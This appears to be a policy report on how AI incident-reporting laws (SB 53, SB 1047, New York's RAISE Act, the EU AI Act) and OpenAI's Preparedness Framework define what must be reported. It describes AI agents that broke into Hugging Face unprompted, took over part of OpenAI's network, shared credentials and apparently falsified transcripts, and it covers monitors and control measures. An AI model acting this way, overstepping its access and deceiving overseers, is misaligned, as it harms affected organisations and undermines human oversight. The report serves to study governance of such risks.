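The amendments made the items easier to apply. Whether someone has suffered a bodily injury is usually a plain question of fact, much like whether there was physical abuse, which Justice Stewart wanted Georgia's juries to look for. But legislators had said their purpose was partly early warning, and an item that requires an injury can't provide that before the first injury. When Newsom vetoed an earlier bill in 2024, he wrote that California "cannot afford to wait for a major catastrophe to occur", but item two of the law he later signed applies only after one has occurred.

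Even the July wording might not have produced a useful report in time, because the 15-day deadline runs from the day a developer discovers the incident. If that was 20 July 2026, when OpenAI connected its agents to the break-in, the report would have been due on 4 August, two weeks after the company announced the attack. A team at OpenAI had noticed agents using a message board and reaching the internet earlier, around 26 May. On 27 June a security alert led staff to the same test and another improvised board, and the staff on call advised that the test could continue. A report 15 days after the May discovery would have reached the state on about 10 June, a month before the attack on Hugging Face. But the agents had done little damage by then, and it is doubtful that even the July wording applied, so a list meant to give warning has to include some near misses.

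The 24-hour deadline would not have applied, because it covers only incidents that pose a physical danger. Even if the event qualified as a critical safety incident, a developer whose agents were still stealing another company's data could take 15 days to tell the state.

### "Did not meet the threshold"

At a legislative hearing on 10 August 2026, Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at the emergency office, said the attack "did not meet the threshold" for reporting, according to the San Francisco news site Mission Local. He spoke sixteen days before Wijk and colleagues published their findings about falsified transcripts, so he may have had little evidence to consider under item four.

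A spokesperson for the office later told Mission Local that the law was never meant to require a report each time an AI company has a cybersecurity problem. That is a fair reason to narrow the list, since officials responsible for AI safety have no reason to read about the theft of a company's payroll records. But a law can exclude payroll theft and still cover an attack that an AI model carries out without instructions. The legislature's findings mention AI-enabled hacking and loss of control, and this attack involved both. Given the law's purpose, the list was under-inclusive, unless item four did require a report.

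Mission Local reported that models from Anthropic and Meta had also gained unauthorised access to outside organisations' systems in 2026, and that SB 53 did not cover those cases either. In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), Anthropic examined four break-ins by its Claude models during security tests and found no attempt at concealment. Item four would therefore not cover those four break-ins even if a court read its last clause broadly.

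Compulsory reporting could add to the accounts these companies published of what had happened. In September, Reuters connected OpenAI's agents to the hijacking of a German website in May, an incident the company had not disclosed. Voluntary disclosure also lets the company decide what investigators may examine, as the agreement with METR and Redwood shows.

Newsom's office defended SB 53 as "designed to be updated", which is only partly true of its list of critical safety incidents. From 2027, the state's technology department must recommend each year whether to change the definitions of a frontier model and a frontier developer, which determine who has to obey the law. According to the committee's September analysis, this review does not cover the definition of a critical safety incident. The legislature can amend that definition, but nothing in the law prompts it to.

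*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a Carnegie Endowment for International Peace report with Scott Singer as lead writer, treats producing evidence for later policy as the main purpose of SB 53. It calls the law "a critical first step" but says California still needs to ensure that the government receives enough information about serious incidents. If the law is meant to produce evidence, a narrow list of incidents does more harm than it would in a law that only punished companies, because policymakers lose the evidence that the missing reports would have provided.

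### The vetoed bill and New York's law

State Senator Scott Wiener sponsored SB 53 after Newsom vetoed his stronger bill, SB 1047, in 2024. Wiener told Mission Local that SB 1047 would have covered the attack, "given the multiple state pathways to trigger the bill".

The bill's text largely supports Wiener. It defined a reportable incident as any of four kinds of event that demonstrably increased the risk of a critical harm, even if nobody was hurt. Two of the four fit the attack well: a model acting autonomously when no user had asked it to, and a critical failure of technical or administrative controls. A developer would have had 72 hours to tell the Attorney General.

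Two of the bill's conditions could still have excluded the attack. The bill covered only models that cost more than $100 million to train. OpenAI describes the main model in the attack as comparable in scale to GPT-5.6 Sol, one of its commercial models, so it may well have cost that much, but training costs have been falling. The incident also had to increase the risk of a critical harm, which meant mass casualties, at least $500 million in damage from certain causes, or something comparably grave. OpenAI could have argued that the attack revealed an existing danger without increasing it, just as a failed brake test doesn't make a car more dangerous.

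That objection is probably factually wrong, because the agents shared working credentials and attack methods, which made further break-ins easier during the attack. Wiener's claim is more likely right than wrong, though it is less certain than it sounds.

SB 1047 would also have required safety protocols before training, the ability to shut a model down, and outside audits. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode AI, told Mission Local that mandatory audits and similar duties could have helped prevent such incidents, which is plausible but impossible to check. Representatives Zoe Lofgren and Ro Khanna, who had opposed the bill, said after the attack that they did not regret doing so.

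New York's RAISE Act, as legislators first passed it in June 2025, avoided the brake-test problem. Its list of events closely resembled SB 1047's, but an event only had to provide demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm, which an incident that reveals an existing danger can do. The attack would very likely have qualified, since it fitted the same two kinds of event and gave good reason to think a larger attack was possible. But the Act didn't define "increased", so a developer could have disputed how much the evidence showed.

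New York later amended the Act to bring it closer to SB 53. The amended list loses this advantage to whatever extent it repeats California's requirement of an injury. The Act's reporting deadline is still shorter than California's. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, gives it as 72 hours.

SB 1047 and the first RAISE Act required increased risk, instead of actual harm, for every incident on their lists, so near misses could count. SB 53 applies the increased-risk requirement only to deception, where it excludes some cases, and its other items require death, injury or a catastrophe. The requirement is vague in all three texts.

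### OpenAI's proposed item

On 21 August 2026, OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53. The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* calls OpenAI the first major AI lab to seek changes to the law. OpenAI wanted developers to monitor frontier models during training and evaluation for potential serious incidents, meaning conduct that "could bypass a third party's security controls" and compromise that party's "confidential information".

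OpenAI's item describes the Hugging Face attack almost exactly. Legislators often added aggravating factors in the same way, after a particular murder, and sometimes the existing list already covered that murder. OpenAI's item would at least fill a gap, and the word "could" means a developer would not have to wait for harm.

But the wording follows the last attack too closely. It would leave out the agents' takeover of part of OpenAI's own network between 13 and 19 July, because OpenAI is not a third party. That takeover may worry people concerned about loss of control more, since a model that can take over its developer's systems might be able to disable the monitoring there. An agent that shut down a hospital's computers without reading any files would not clearly fit either, because it would not have compromised confidential information. The hijacking of the German website might not fit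 for the same reason.

The item is also too broad if read literally. Any model that does well on a hacking test has shown conduct that "could" defeat someone's security, even if the test took place on a sealed computer and nothing went wrong, so a company could have to report its ordinary test results. Legislators could avoid much of this by covering only conduct outside the limits the developer had set for the model, whether the system it entered belonged to the developer or to someone else. This limit is this reference's suggestion and is not in any bill.

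OpenAI's motives are open to question. It opposed SB 1047 and did not support SB 53 until Newsom had signed it. A duty that its rivals shared would also burden it less than one it took on alone. This doesn't make the proposal worse, but it may help explain why the proposed item is so narrow.

OpenAI made the request in the final days of California's legislative session, and The Next Web reported doubts that the changes could pass in time. Searches in early December found no sign that legislators had adopted them. Ziosi and colleagues' report, published on 10 November, still listed incident reporting among the things California needed to improve.

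### A lawsuit under general laws

The state did eventually act against OpenAI, but by another route. On 16 November 2026, Attorney General Rob Bonta sued the company over the attack. His announcement, *It’s the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026), accuses OpenAI of misleading and endangering the public by testing advanced models without adequate safeguards. The *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites two laws in its heading, neither specific to AI: the Unfair Competition Law, which prohibits unfair and unlawful business practices, and a section of the Civil Code on public nuisance.

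In Kaplow's terms, these laws are standards. A court will decide what counted as unfair only after hearing both sides argue about what OpenAI did. Because the laws are broad, Bonta can pursue conduct that no item in SB 53 plainly covers, including the company's alleged failure to act on earlier warnings. Smalley (2026) reports in *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents* that Bonta wants a court order against the practices, the return of money that people lost because of them, and penalties of $2,500 per violation. OpenAI replied that it had published a detailed report, notified the organisations affected and strengthened its safeguards. It also said the lawsuit singled it out over a problem that every major AI lab had identified. No court has yet ruled on the claims.

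The state can punish a company under general laws after something goes wrong, but it needs another way to find out. According to the complaint, OpenAI told Bonta's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, then answered subpoenas with little more than "a smattering of publicly available information". OpenAI says it has engaged constructively with the office. The emergency office worried about having to hear of every incident. Some of these incidents were probably trivial, but if the complaint's number is right and SB 53 had required a short report on each, the emergency office would have had only about 80 more documents to read from one of the world's largest AI companies.

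## The European Union's AI Act: lists that regulators can amend

California can change SB 53's list of incidents only by passing a new law. The European Union's AI Act, in force since 1 August 2024, lets the European Commission, the EU's executive, amend some of its lists without a new law, because the drafters expected them to become outdated. But in early 2026, a scandal over sexualised images exposed a gap in a list that the Commission had no power to change.

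### What the Act lists and who can change it

Article 5 lists practices that the Act bans, such as manipulative AI that causes significant harm. Annex III lists high-risk uses under eight headings, including education, employment and law enforcement. A company must meet safety requirements before it sells a system for any of these uses.

Article 3(49)'s list of serious incidents covers deaths, serious harm to health, property or the environment, disruption of critical infrastructure, and breaches of EU obligations that protect fundamental rights, according to draft guidance from the European Commission (2025). The item on fundamental rights makes this list wider than SB 53's, since a hiring tool that discriminates unlawfully could qualify without injuring anyone. But the reporting duty in Article 73 applies only to providers of high-risk systems, the companies that put them on the market.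 A provider has at most 15 days to report after learning of an incident, and less time for deaths and disrupted infrastructure, according to SpringLex's *Article 73 Reporting of serious incidents* (2024). *AI Act incident notification* (2024) warns that people may find it hard to judge seriousness consistently.

| List | Consequence | Who can change it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Prohibited practices (Article 5) | A ban | Parliament and Council |
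| High-risk uses (Annex III) | Safety requirements | Commission |
| The eight headings in Annex III | Limits on which uses the Commission can add | Parliament and Council |
| Serious incidents (Article 3(49)) | A report | Parliament and Council |
| Computing threshold for general-purpose models (Article 51) | Extra duties for the developer | Commission |

The elected European Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states' governments, together pass the EU's laws. They can give the Commission the power to amend less essential parts of a law by a measure called a delegated act. Either the Parliament or the Council can block a delegated act within three months, and either can revoke the Commission's power at any time.

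The Commission must also review Article 5 and Annex III once a year, according to the European Commission's *Article 112*. That review does not cover the definition of a serious incident, and neither does California's yearly review.

### Adding a high-risk use

Under Article 7, the Commission may add a use to Annex III if the use comes under one of the eight headings and its risk is at least equal to that of the uses already listed. *Article 7*, as published on artificialintelligenceact.eu, sets out eleven criteria for judging the risk. They include how widely people use the system, whether it has already caused harm, whether those affected can opt out, whether the damage is reversible, how much good the system does, and whether other EU laws already deal with the problem. The Commission can also remove a use that no longer poses a significant risk, provided overall protection does not fall.

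State legislators who added aggravating factors after notorious murders faced no such test. The comparison is this report's own, and the European condition seems a sensible way to limit that kind of growth.

The condition about headings is more of a problem because it lets the Commission add a use only if it fits one of the eight existing headings. The Commission can add another way of screening job applicants, for example, but perhaps not therapy chatbots. It found that most of these chatbots match no use now in Annex III, and it is not obvious which heading they would come under. The Commission's first review of the headings is not due until August 2028, and changing them would take a new law. Its power to update the list is therefore weakest for the new kinds of harm that a fixed list is most likely to miss.

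### A threshold that officials can correct in both directions

The Act has separate rules for general-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots. It imposes extra duties on developers of models with "systemic risk", roughly the large-scale risks that come with the most advanced capabilities. The European Commission's *Article 51* presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training took more than 10<sup>25</sup> operations, a tenth of the figure in SB 53.

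A developer can contest the presumption by showing that its model's capabilities do not create such a risk, as Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025) explains. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold if it has equivalent capabilities or impact, on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of scientists. Annex XIII gives the criteria, which include the model's size, training data and benchmark scores, how autonomously it can act, and how many people and businesses use it.

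European officials can correct both over-inclusion and under-inclusion, whereas a capital jury can correct only over-inclusion. (Again, this comparison does not come from a source.) But officials can correct under-inclusion only if someone notices the model, because a developer below the threshold has no duty to report it.

Officials can make these corrections one model at a time, but the threshold itself can still grow out of date. In *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024), the European Commission expected the threshold to cover a handful of companies. But at Claude 3.7's price per operation, a model at the threshold would have cost only a few million dollars. The European Commission's *Recital 111* calls the threshold "initial" and says it should change as hardware and algorithms improve. Article 51 requires the Commission to amend it when necessary, but the official text of July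 2026 still sets it at 10<sup>25</sup> operations.

One alternative is to set no numerical threshold. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (Qiao, Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2026) defines frontier AI by its capabilities and lets the boundary move with the technology. That works well in a research report, but a company needs to know before it trains a model whether the law will apply.

### Named and unnamed risks in the Code of Practice

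The Act requires developers to assess systemic risks but does not list those risks. The safety chapter of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which independent experts drafted and the Commission published in July 2025, names four that every signatory must examine: help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation of people. Signatories must also look for other systemic risks.

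A developer starts from five broad kinds of risk: to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights and society as a whole. It lists the risks of each kind that its model might pose, using research, experience with similar models, past incidents and near misses, and any warnings from the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models. It then decides which are systemic. For each systemic risk, it must work out how the harm could happen, test the model, compare the result with a level of risk it has said it will accept, and explain its reasoning to the AI Office.

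Unlike Georgia's catch-all factor, the Code calls for the company to search for risks and record what it finds, so an official can at least check that the search took place. This is an improvement, but the company still decides which risks count.

The Grok images show how much that decision matters. The Code's examples of risks to consider include intimate images made without consent, and xAI, the developer of Grok, signed the safety chapter in 2025. But a systemic risk has to be specific to the most advanced models, and much simpler image generators can produce fake nudes, so a developer could consider the risk and conclude in good faith that it isn't systemic.

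The Code also widens the list of incidents. Signatories agree to report serious cybersecurity breaches within five days, even if nobody was hurt. This appears to fit the attack on Hugging Face better than anything in SB 53, although it is less clear how the Code treats a model still in testing. The Code's drafters could add this item, whereas the Commission has no power to add it to Article 3(49). However, companies choose whether to sign, and the EU's legislators describe such codes as having "limited legal effect".

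### From the Grok images to a ban

In early 2026, users of Grok, the chatbot built into the social network X, generated thousands of nude images of real people, including minors, according to The Brussels Times' *EU ban on AI nudification tools takes effect* (2026). The EU responded by banning such tools through the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to the AI Act that the Commission had proposed in November 2025 mainly to simplify the rules. Brussels Signal's *EU bans AI ‘nudifier’ apps and delays wider AI Act rules* (2026) links the ban directly to the outrage over Grok.

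The table counts days from 1 January 2026, a rough starting point because the images spread over several weeks around the new year.

| Date | Step | Days |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 19 November 2025 | Commission proposes the Omnibus | – |
| 26 March 2026 | Parliament adopts amendments, including a ban | 84 |
| 7 May | Parliament and Council reach a political agreement | 126 |
| 16 June | Parliament approves the text | 166 |
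| 29 June | Council approves it | 179 |
| 8 July | The presidents of both institutions sign it | 188 |
| 27 July | It enters into force, three days after publication | 207 |
| 2 December | The ban applies | 335 |

The March date comes from the European Parliament's amendments (2026), and the May date comes from the European Commission's *EU agrees to simplify AI rules to boost innovation* (2026). The later steps are in the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), and the European Commission's *AI Act ban on nudification apps starts applying* (2026) confirms the last step.

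The delay lasted about eleven months. Reaching an agreement took only 126 days, while formal approval, publication and a 128-day grace period before the ban applied took the other 209.

The process normally takes longer than eleven months. The Omnibus was already before Parliament when the scandal broke, so members who wanted a ban could add it to that bill. The AI Act itself took more than three years from proposal to entry into force.

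The delay is also longer when counted from the first warning. Between 6 June and 18 July 2025, the Commission asked the public whether the Act's lists needed changes, and several respondents raised AI systems that generate nude images. The ban began to apply more than 16 months after that consultation closed.

### What the law already covered

In its first yearly review, *Report adopted pursuant to Article 112(1) of Regulation (EU) 2024/1689* (2026), the European Commission considered whether two existing bans in Article 5 covered AI systems that undress people in photographs. One concerns manipulative or deceptive techniques, and the other concerns exploiting people who are vulnerable because of age, disability or hardship. The Commission decided that neither applied, because such a system does not manipulate the person in the photograph into doing anything harmful. The list is clearly under-inclusive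 here, because the Commission describes Article 5 as being for practices that are especially abusive and violate fundamental rights, and these systems fit that description well.

The review is dated 20 May 2026, 13 days after negotiators agreed to close the gap. The Act's procedure for finding missing items found this one, but too late to influence the decision.

Other laws did cover much of the conduct. The Omnibus notes that it may also violate criminal law, including national laws based on EU directives about child sexual abuse and violence against women, and that victims may have remedies under national rules on privacy and image rights. The Digital Services Act requires very large platforms such as X to assess and reduce the risks their services create. The Commission used this broad existing standard to open an investigation of X on 26 January 2026, about ten months before the new rule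 applied.

The AI Act's own duty to label deepfakes was less useful. It began only on 2 August 2026, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026), and a label does little to help someone when a fake nude photograph of them is circulating.

The ban was still worth adding. Criminal law mostly concerns the person who makes or shares an image, and the Digital Services Act concerns the platform. A small company that sells a nudification app but runs no platform might not be covered by either.

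### How the new item works

The ban covers AI systems that generate or alter realistic images, video, audio "or similar material" showing an identifiable person's intimate parts or sexual activity without that person's explicit consent. A second item covers child sexual abuse material. A company breaks the rule if it sells a system intended for this purpose, or if such output is a foreseeable and reproducible result of the system's design and the company has no "reasonable and adequate" safeguards. A user breaks it only by using a system for that purpose.

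This is better drafting than a ban on "nudification apps" would have been, because it defines the harm without depending on a particular technique and covers general chatbots with poor safeguards as well as dedicated apps. Officials must still judge whether a safeguard is adequate, but the Omnibus gives them things to look for, such as filters, refusal training and a way to report misuse.

The item is still shaped by the scandal that prompted it. Respondents to the 2025 consultation had also complained about other "malicious and degrading deepfakes", but the new ban does not cover, for example, a realistic, non-sexual deepfake of a named schoolgirl being beaten.

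Companies that break the rule risk a fine of up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher (Jarovsky, 2026, *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*). Enforcement may be uneven at first. The Brussels Times reported that 81 members of the European Parliament were worried that Belgium, Austria and Croatia had no proper enforcement framework. That should matter less for Grok, because the Omnibus makes the AI Office responsible for AI built into very large platforms.

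### The postponement of high-risk duties

The law that added the ban also postponed the duties for high-risk systems. For the uses in Annex III, the start moved by 16 months, from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. For AI in products that already have their own safety laws, such as medical devices, it moved by a year to 2 August 2028. Legislators said they postponed the duties because technical standards were late and many countries had not set up the authorities they needed.

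The list that the Commission can amend has no practical effect yet, because the rules for classifying a system as high-risk are among those postponed. Article 73 therefore seems to have no systems to apply to before December 2027, even though enforcement of the Act began in August 2026. It is also uncertain when the Commission's power to amend Annex III begins. Artificialintelligenceact.eu dates Article 7 to December 2027, because that article belongs to a postponed part of the Act, while Article 97 grants the power from August 2024. In its review, the Commission treats the power as one it already has.

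### The Commission's first review

The Commission had not used its power to add high-risk uses to Annex III by May 2026, when the review proposed no change to the list. It is unlikely to have finished adding one since, because a delegated act normally has to wait three months for objections and many member states had just told the Commission that it was too early to amend the list.

For its review, the Commission received 547 responses to a consultation, about a fifth of which proposed changes to Annex III. It also sorted 3,791 incidents that the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, had collected between January 2024 and May 2025. Nearly half were outside the Act or covered well enough by other EU laws. Some 1,100 incidents, about 30%, deserved a closer look, and roughly a third of those concerned areas in Annex III.

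Within that third, the Commission found "a considerable number" of incidents that came under one of the eight headings but did not clearly match any listed use. Many were political disinformation campaigns. The Commission put these on a list for further monitoring, along with therapy chatbots, AI used in debt collection and several other uses. It also rejected some candidates. Cameras that detect traffic offences, for example, seemed less dangerous than the police uses already listed, because a traffic fine is less intrusive than a criminal charge.

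Comparing a list with a collection of real incidents is a good way to look for cases the list misses, and researchers on capital punishment had nothing like it. But the OECD's database relies mostly on news reports, many incidents happened outside Europe, and the summaries were often too short to classify. The Commission therefore avoided giving exact proportions. The data also stop seven months before the Grok scandal, so a yearly review that takes another year to publish will tend to confirm what newspapers have already reported.

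Member states argued that nobody could judge the lists until the rules had applied for a while. That is reasonable for needless items, whose burden shows up only when companies have to comply. It is a weaker reason to delay looking for missing items, because the incidents had already happened and the Commission could compare them with the text.

### Speed, certainty and control

The main argument for letting regulators update lists is speed. If the Commission had been able to add nudification to a list itself, it might have acted within months, without needing a bill that happened to be passing through Parliament. It would also have had to apply published criteria, which legislators reacting to a scandal can ignore.

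One objection is that companies need to know the rules before they spend money on a product. The Commission had proposed that high-risk duties begin six months after it confirmed that standards were ready, with a final deadline in December 2027. Members of Parliament insisted on fixed dates for "predictability and legal certainty", according to the European Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence Act*. Michael McNamara, who helped lead the negotiations, says in the European Parliament's *AI Act* that the purpose of the whole law is legal certainty.

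Legislation did not give companies much certainty either. The Omnibus postponed the high-risk duties on 27 July 2026, six days before they were due to begin. Companies had known of the political agreement since May, but a careful company would have spent two years preparing for the original date. A delegated act with a three-month wait and a reasonable grace period need not be more disruptive.

The objection about political control is stronger, at least for bans. The Omnibus acknowledges that the nudification ban restricts freedom of expression and the freedom to run a business, and it defends both restrictions at length. Elected politicians should make such decisions. Political control matters for removals too, because the Commission can shorten Annex III, and companies that find the high-risk duties expensive will press it to do so. Parliament and the Council can block a delegated act,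 which gives some protection, but only if their members notice the act in time.

These objections are much weaker against a duty to report. A mistaken addition to the list of serious incidents would create some paperwork for companies, and the Commission could remove it the following year. Yet the Act lets the Commission add to the list that triggers expensive safety requirements, while only legislators can add to the list of incidents.

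## OpenAI's capability thresholds for cyber risk

OpenAI itself decides which dangerous abilities to test its models for and what it must do when a model has one. It first published these rules, called the Preparedness Framework, in December 2023. The second version, *Preparedness Framework* (2025), relies on capability criteria, so its triggers can apply before a model has harmed anyone. OpenAI can amend the framework without a new law or a delegated act.

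In 2026, OpenAI released two models that strained the framework's rules on hacking: GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model, in February, and Astra in September.

### High and Critical

The framework tracks three kinds of capability: biological and chemical, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement (the ability to speed up AI research). It covers only severe harm, which OpenAI defines as thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. SB 53 sets a far lower threshold of 50 people or $1 billion.

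Each kind of capability has two levels. A High capability significantly increases the risk of severe harm through existing routes, while a Critical one creates a new route to severe harm with no close precedent.

A model has High cyber capability if it "removes existing bottlenecks to scaling cyber operations". The framework gives two examples of how it might do so:

- "automating end-to-end cyber operations against reasonably hardened targets";
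- "automating the discovery and exploitation of operationally relevant vulnerabilities".

A model can reach Critical in two ways. The first is that, when equipped with tools and working without human help, it can break into many hardened critical systems in real use by finding and building its own zero-day exploits, "of all severity levels". A zero-day exploit attacks a flaw that the software's makers do not yet know about. The second is that, when someone gives the model nothing more than a broad goal, it can plan a novel kind of cyberattack on a hardened target and carry it out from start to finish.

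Words such as "many", "novel" and "hardened" leave a lot to judgment. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a 2025 critique, called the High threshold vague and the Critical one extremely high. It also warned that AI might greatly help human hackers before it automated their work, which a threshold based on automation could miss.

If a model reaches the High threshold, OpenAI must keep it under strict security during development and add safeguards against misuse before releasing it. Before large-scale internal use, OpenAI must also add safeguards against misalignment, in case the model acts against its developer's intentions. If a model reaches the Critical threshold, OpenAI must "halt further development" until it has specified safeguards and security standards adequate for that level. The 2025 text described High security in detail but set no such standard for Critical. OpenAI said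 it expected to update the framework before any model reached Critical.

### Who decides, and on what evidence

Staff first run automated tests. For each test, OpenAI has chosen in advance a score that indicates a model may have reached a given capability level. Staff test a version of the model that rarely refuses requests on safety grounds, because refusals would hide what it can do. OpenAI still treats the results as a lower bound, since someone may later find a better way to draw out the model's abilities.

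The results go to the Safety Advisory Group, which is made up of OpenAI leaders. The group can decide whether the model has reached a level or ask for a deeper study, perhaps with outside experts. The framework calls for "holistic judgment" of all the evidence, so a high test score alone does not decide the result. The group then reads a second report, on safeguards, and recommends whether to release the model.

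The chief executive, or someone the chief executive names, makes the final decision and can make it without the group. The company's leadership appoints the group's members to one-year terms. A committee of the board oversees these decisions, and the board can reverse them.

### GPT-5.3-Codex and the missing safeguards

OpenAI had expected its models to reach the High level. Its best models' scores on a capture-the-flag exercise, where a hacker has to find a hidden piece of text, rose from 27% in August 2025 to 76% in November, according to Axios' *New OpenAI models likely pose "high" cybersecurity risk, company says* (2025). By December, the company was planning as though each new model might reach that level.

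OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex on 5 February 2026. Chief executive Sam Altman wrote on X that it was "our first model that hits 'high' for cybersecurity" (Fortune, 2026). However, in the *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026), the safety report published with the model, OpenAI wrote that it had no definitive evidence that the model was High but was treating it as High because it could not rule this out.

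OpenAI relied on three tests: capture-the-flag challenges, attacks on real flaws in web applications, and simulated break-ins to whole networks. Earlier models had fallen short on at least one, but this model passed the thresholds for all three. In the network test it completed 12 of 15 scenarios, while its predecessor completed eight.

A model passed a network scenario if it succeeded at least once in 16 attempts. If the attempts were independent, a model with a 10% chance of success on each would pass about 81% of the time (1 − 0.9<sup>16</sup>). This rule is reasonable for a warning sign, because an attacker can also try again, but a pass shows little about the model's reliability. OpenAI acknowledged that the simulated networks lacked the active defences of a hardened target, and that passing all three tests was necessary but not sufficient for High.

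On their own, however, tests by Irregular, an outside security lab, gave no reason to rate GPT-5.3-Codex above GPT-5.2-thinking, an older model that OpenAI had not rated High. GPT-5.3-Codex averaged 86% on simulated network attacks, 72% on finding and exploiting flaws, and 53% on evading detection. GPT-5.2-thinking scored 100%, 80% and 53%. The older model ran in different software, which may account for the gap.

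By this report's own comparison, OpenAI's approach reverses the burden of proof in capital cases. A Georgia jury had to reject an aggravating factor if it had a reasonable doubt, whereas OpenAI applied safeguards to GPT-5.3-Codex because it was unsure whether the model had reached the High threshold. This seems right for a capability criterion, because mistakenly rating a model High adds expense and some inconvenience, while mistakenly rating it lower may allow the release of a dangerous model with too little protection.

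The dispute began over which safeguards the rating required. *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had released the model without the misalignment safeguards its framework required. If that is true, OpenAI may have broken SB 53, which requires large developers to follow the safety frameworks they publish.

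OpenAI replied that those safeguards were needed only when High cyber capability occurred "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to carry out a long series of actions without human direction. It said GPT-5.3-Codex had not shown this ability. It also called the framework's wording "ambiguous" and said it had clarified it in the report published with the model. Nathan Calvin of Encode answered that the wording "doesn't look ambiguous" to him.

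The framework's wording supports the Midas Project's interpretation. For each level, the framework describes the risk and then lists the safeguards. The phrase "in conjunction with a Long-range Autonomy capability" appears in the description of one risk, that a model might get around OpenAI's controls. The safeguard does not include that condition and applies to any High cyber model in "large-scale internal deployment".

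But OpenAI's reading fits the safeguard's purpose, since a model that cannot act alone for long is less likely to escape control. An appendix lists a lack of autonomous capability among the arguments the company may use to show that its safeguards against misalignment are sufficient. OpenAI could therefore have accepted that the requirement applied and argued that it had complied, but it would have had to defend weak evidence. Nolan reports that the company had no definitive way to measure long-range autonomy and relied on proxy tests and its own experts' judgment. The Midas Project pointed out that a less advanced OpenAI model already led global benchmarks for completing tasks autonomously.

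OpenAI also treated uncertainty differently in the two cases. It assumed the model had High cyber capability when it could not rule that out, but assumed the model lacked autonomy when it had no good test for it. A developer that can choose what to assume when it is uncertain about each part of a trigger has a great deal of control over whether the trigger is met.

California's attorney general would neither confirm nor deny an investigation.

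### The models that attacked Hugging Face

In July, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, and several safety experts argued that the models behind the attack had already reached the Critical threshold. Tyler Johnston, founder of the Midas Project, thought a plain reading of the threshold supported this (quoted in Nolan, 2026, *AI safety experts say OpenAI’s rogue models may mean the company has*). But he also saw room for dispute, because the first route to Critical requires exploits "of all severity levels" and the attack may not have included the most severe kind.

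The second route fits better because nobody had given the agents even a high-level goal of attacking Hugging Face, and they still found a way in. OpenAI could argue that the strategy was not novel or that the target was not hardened. It could also argue that hundreds of agents took part, while the threshold describes what "a model" can do. The framework does not explain how to count a group of agents, although running many copies is an obvious way to use a model.

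When Nolan asked whether the models met the Critical standard, OpenAI did not answer directly but said it was conducting a review. On 7 August it said it had assessed GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models involved, as High. It later called Astra the first model it was designating as Critical, so it evidently had not rated the unreleased model in the attack as Critical either.

The attack also renewed the February argument. The agents had operated for days, which looked like long-range autonomy, so OpenAI's earlier reply would no longer excuse it from providing misalignment safeguards. It remained unclear whether a test counted as a "large-scale internal deployment". OpenAI explained in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that it had concentrated its monitoring on internal deployments and the largest training runs, which it considered riskiest, and had not monitored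 every run that used tools. A trigger tied to deployment can miss an accident that happens while the developer is still testing what its model can do.

### What stopped when Astra neared Critical

On 7 August, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out Critical capability in Astra, which had played no part in the Hugging Face attack. OpenAI had reached this conclusion the night before, after several days of tests and expert assessments.

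News of the finding became mixed up with news of pauses that OpenAI had begun because of the attack. The table separates the steps.

| Date in 2026 | What OpenAI did | Reason |
| --- | --- | --- |
| After the attack in July | Stopped research runs in which frontier models could execute code or use tools to reach the internet | Attack |
| July or August | Paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models meant for release | Attack |
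| 7 August | Paused internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter security controls | Astra finding |
| 18 August | Kept its largest planned training run on hold, along with many Astra tasks | Both |
| 28 August | Restarted the large training run | New security requirements in place |
| 1 September | Designated Astra as Critical | Further tests |
| 3 September | Released the model as GPT-6 Astra | Safeguards judged sufficient |

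Work resumed in stages, starting with safety research. Staff moved each task into a more isolated environment and restricted its internet access. Automated monitors checked the models' actions and reasoning. If a monitor found a likely violation of a critical security boundary, staff were expected to pause the task unless they established within 30 minutes that it was a false alarm. OpenAI estimated that this monitoring added about 20% to the computing cost of running the models it covered. Some smaller experimental runs were still on hold in September.

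OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) presents the evidence for the Critical rating. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a public test of turning known flaws into working attacks, but it might have seen the material in training. OpenAI therefore built a new version from 20 serious flaws that had become public more recently. Astra did far better on it than GPT-5.6 Sol, and found and used two previously unknown flaws during the test. In tests led by experts, it broke out of a well-defended browser to run commands on the underlying computer. It also took full control of a hardened operating system from an ordinary user's account.

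This is strong evidence of dangerous ability, but it does not exactly match the threshold's wording. The first route requires exploits in "many" critical systems, but the expert tests OpenAI described involved one browser and one operating system. The company may have had more evidence than it published. It may also have read the threshold broadly out of caution. That would be sensible, but it would contrast with how the company read the misalignment requirement in February.

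It is harder to say whether OpenAI kept its promise to "halt further development". It never stopped all work on Astra. One defence is that the framework requires a halt only until the company has specified adequate safeguards, so work that met the new controls could continue. Another is that OpenAI did not officially designate Astra as Critical until 1 September, by which time it thought the safeguards were sufficient. The second defence is worrying as a general rule, because a developer could postpone a halt by postponing the designation. OpenAI did at least act 25 days before the designation.

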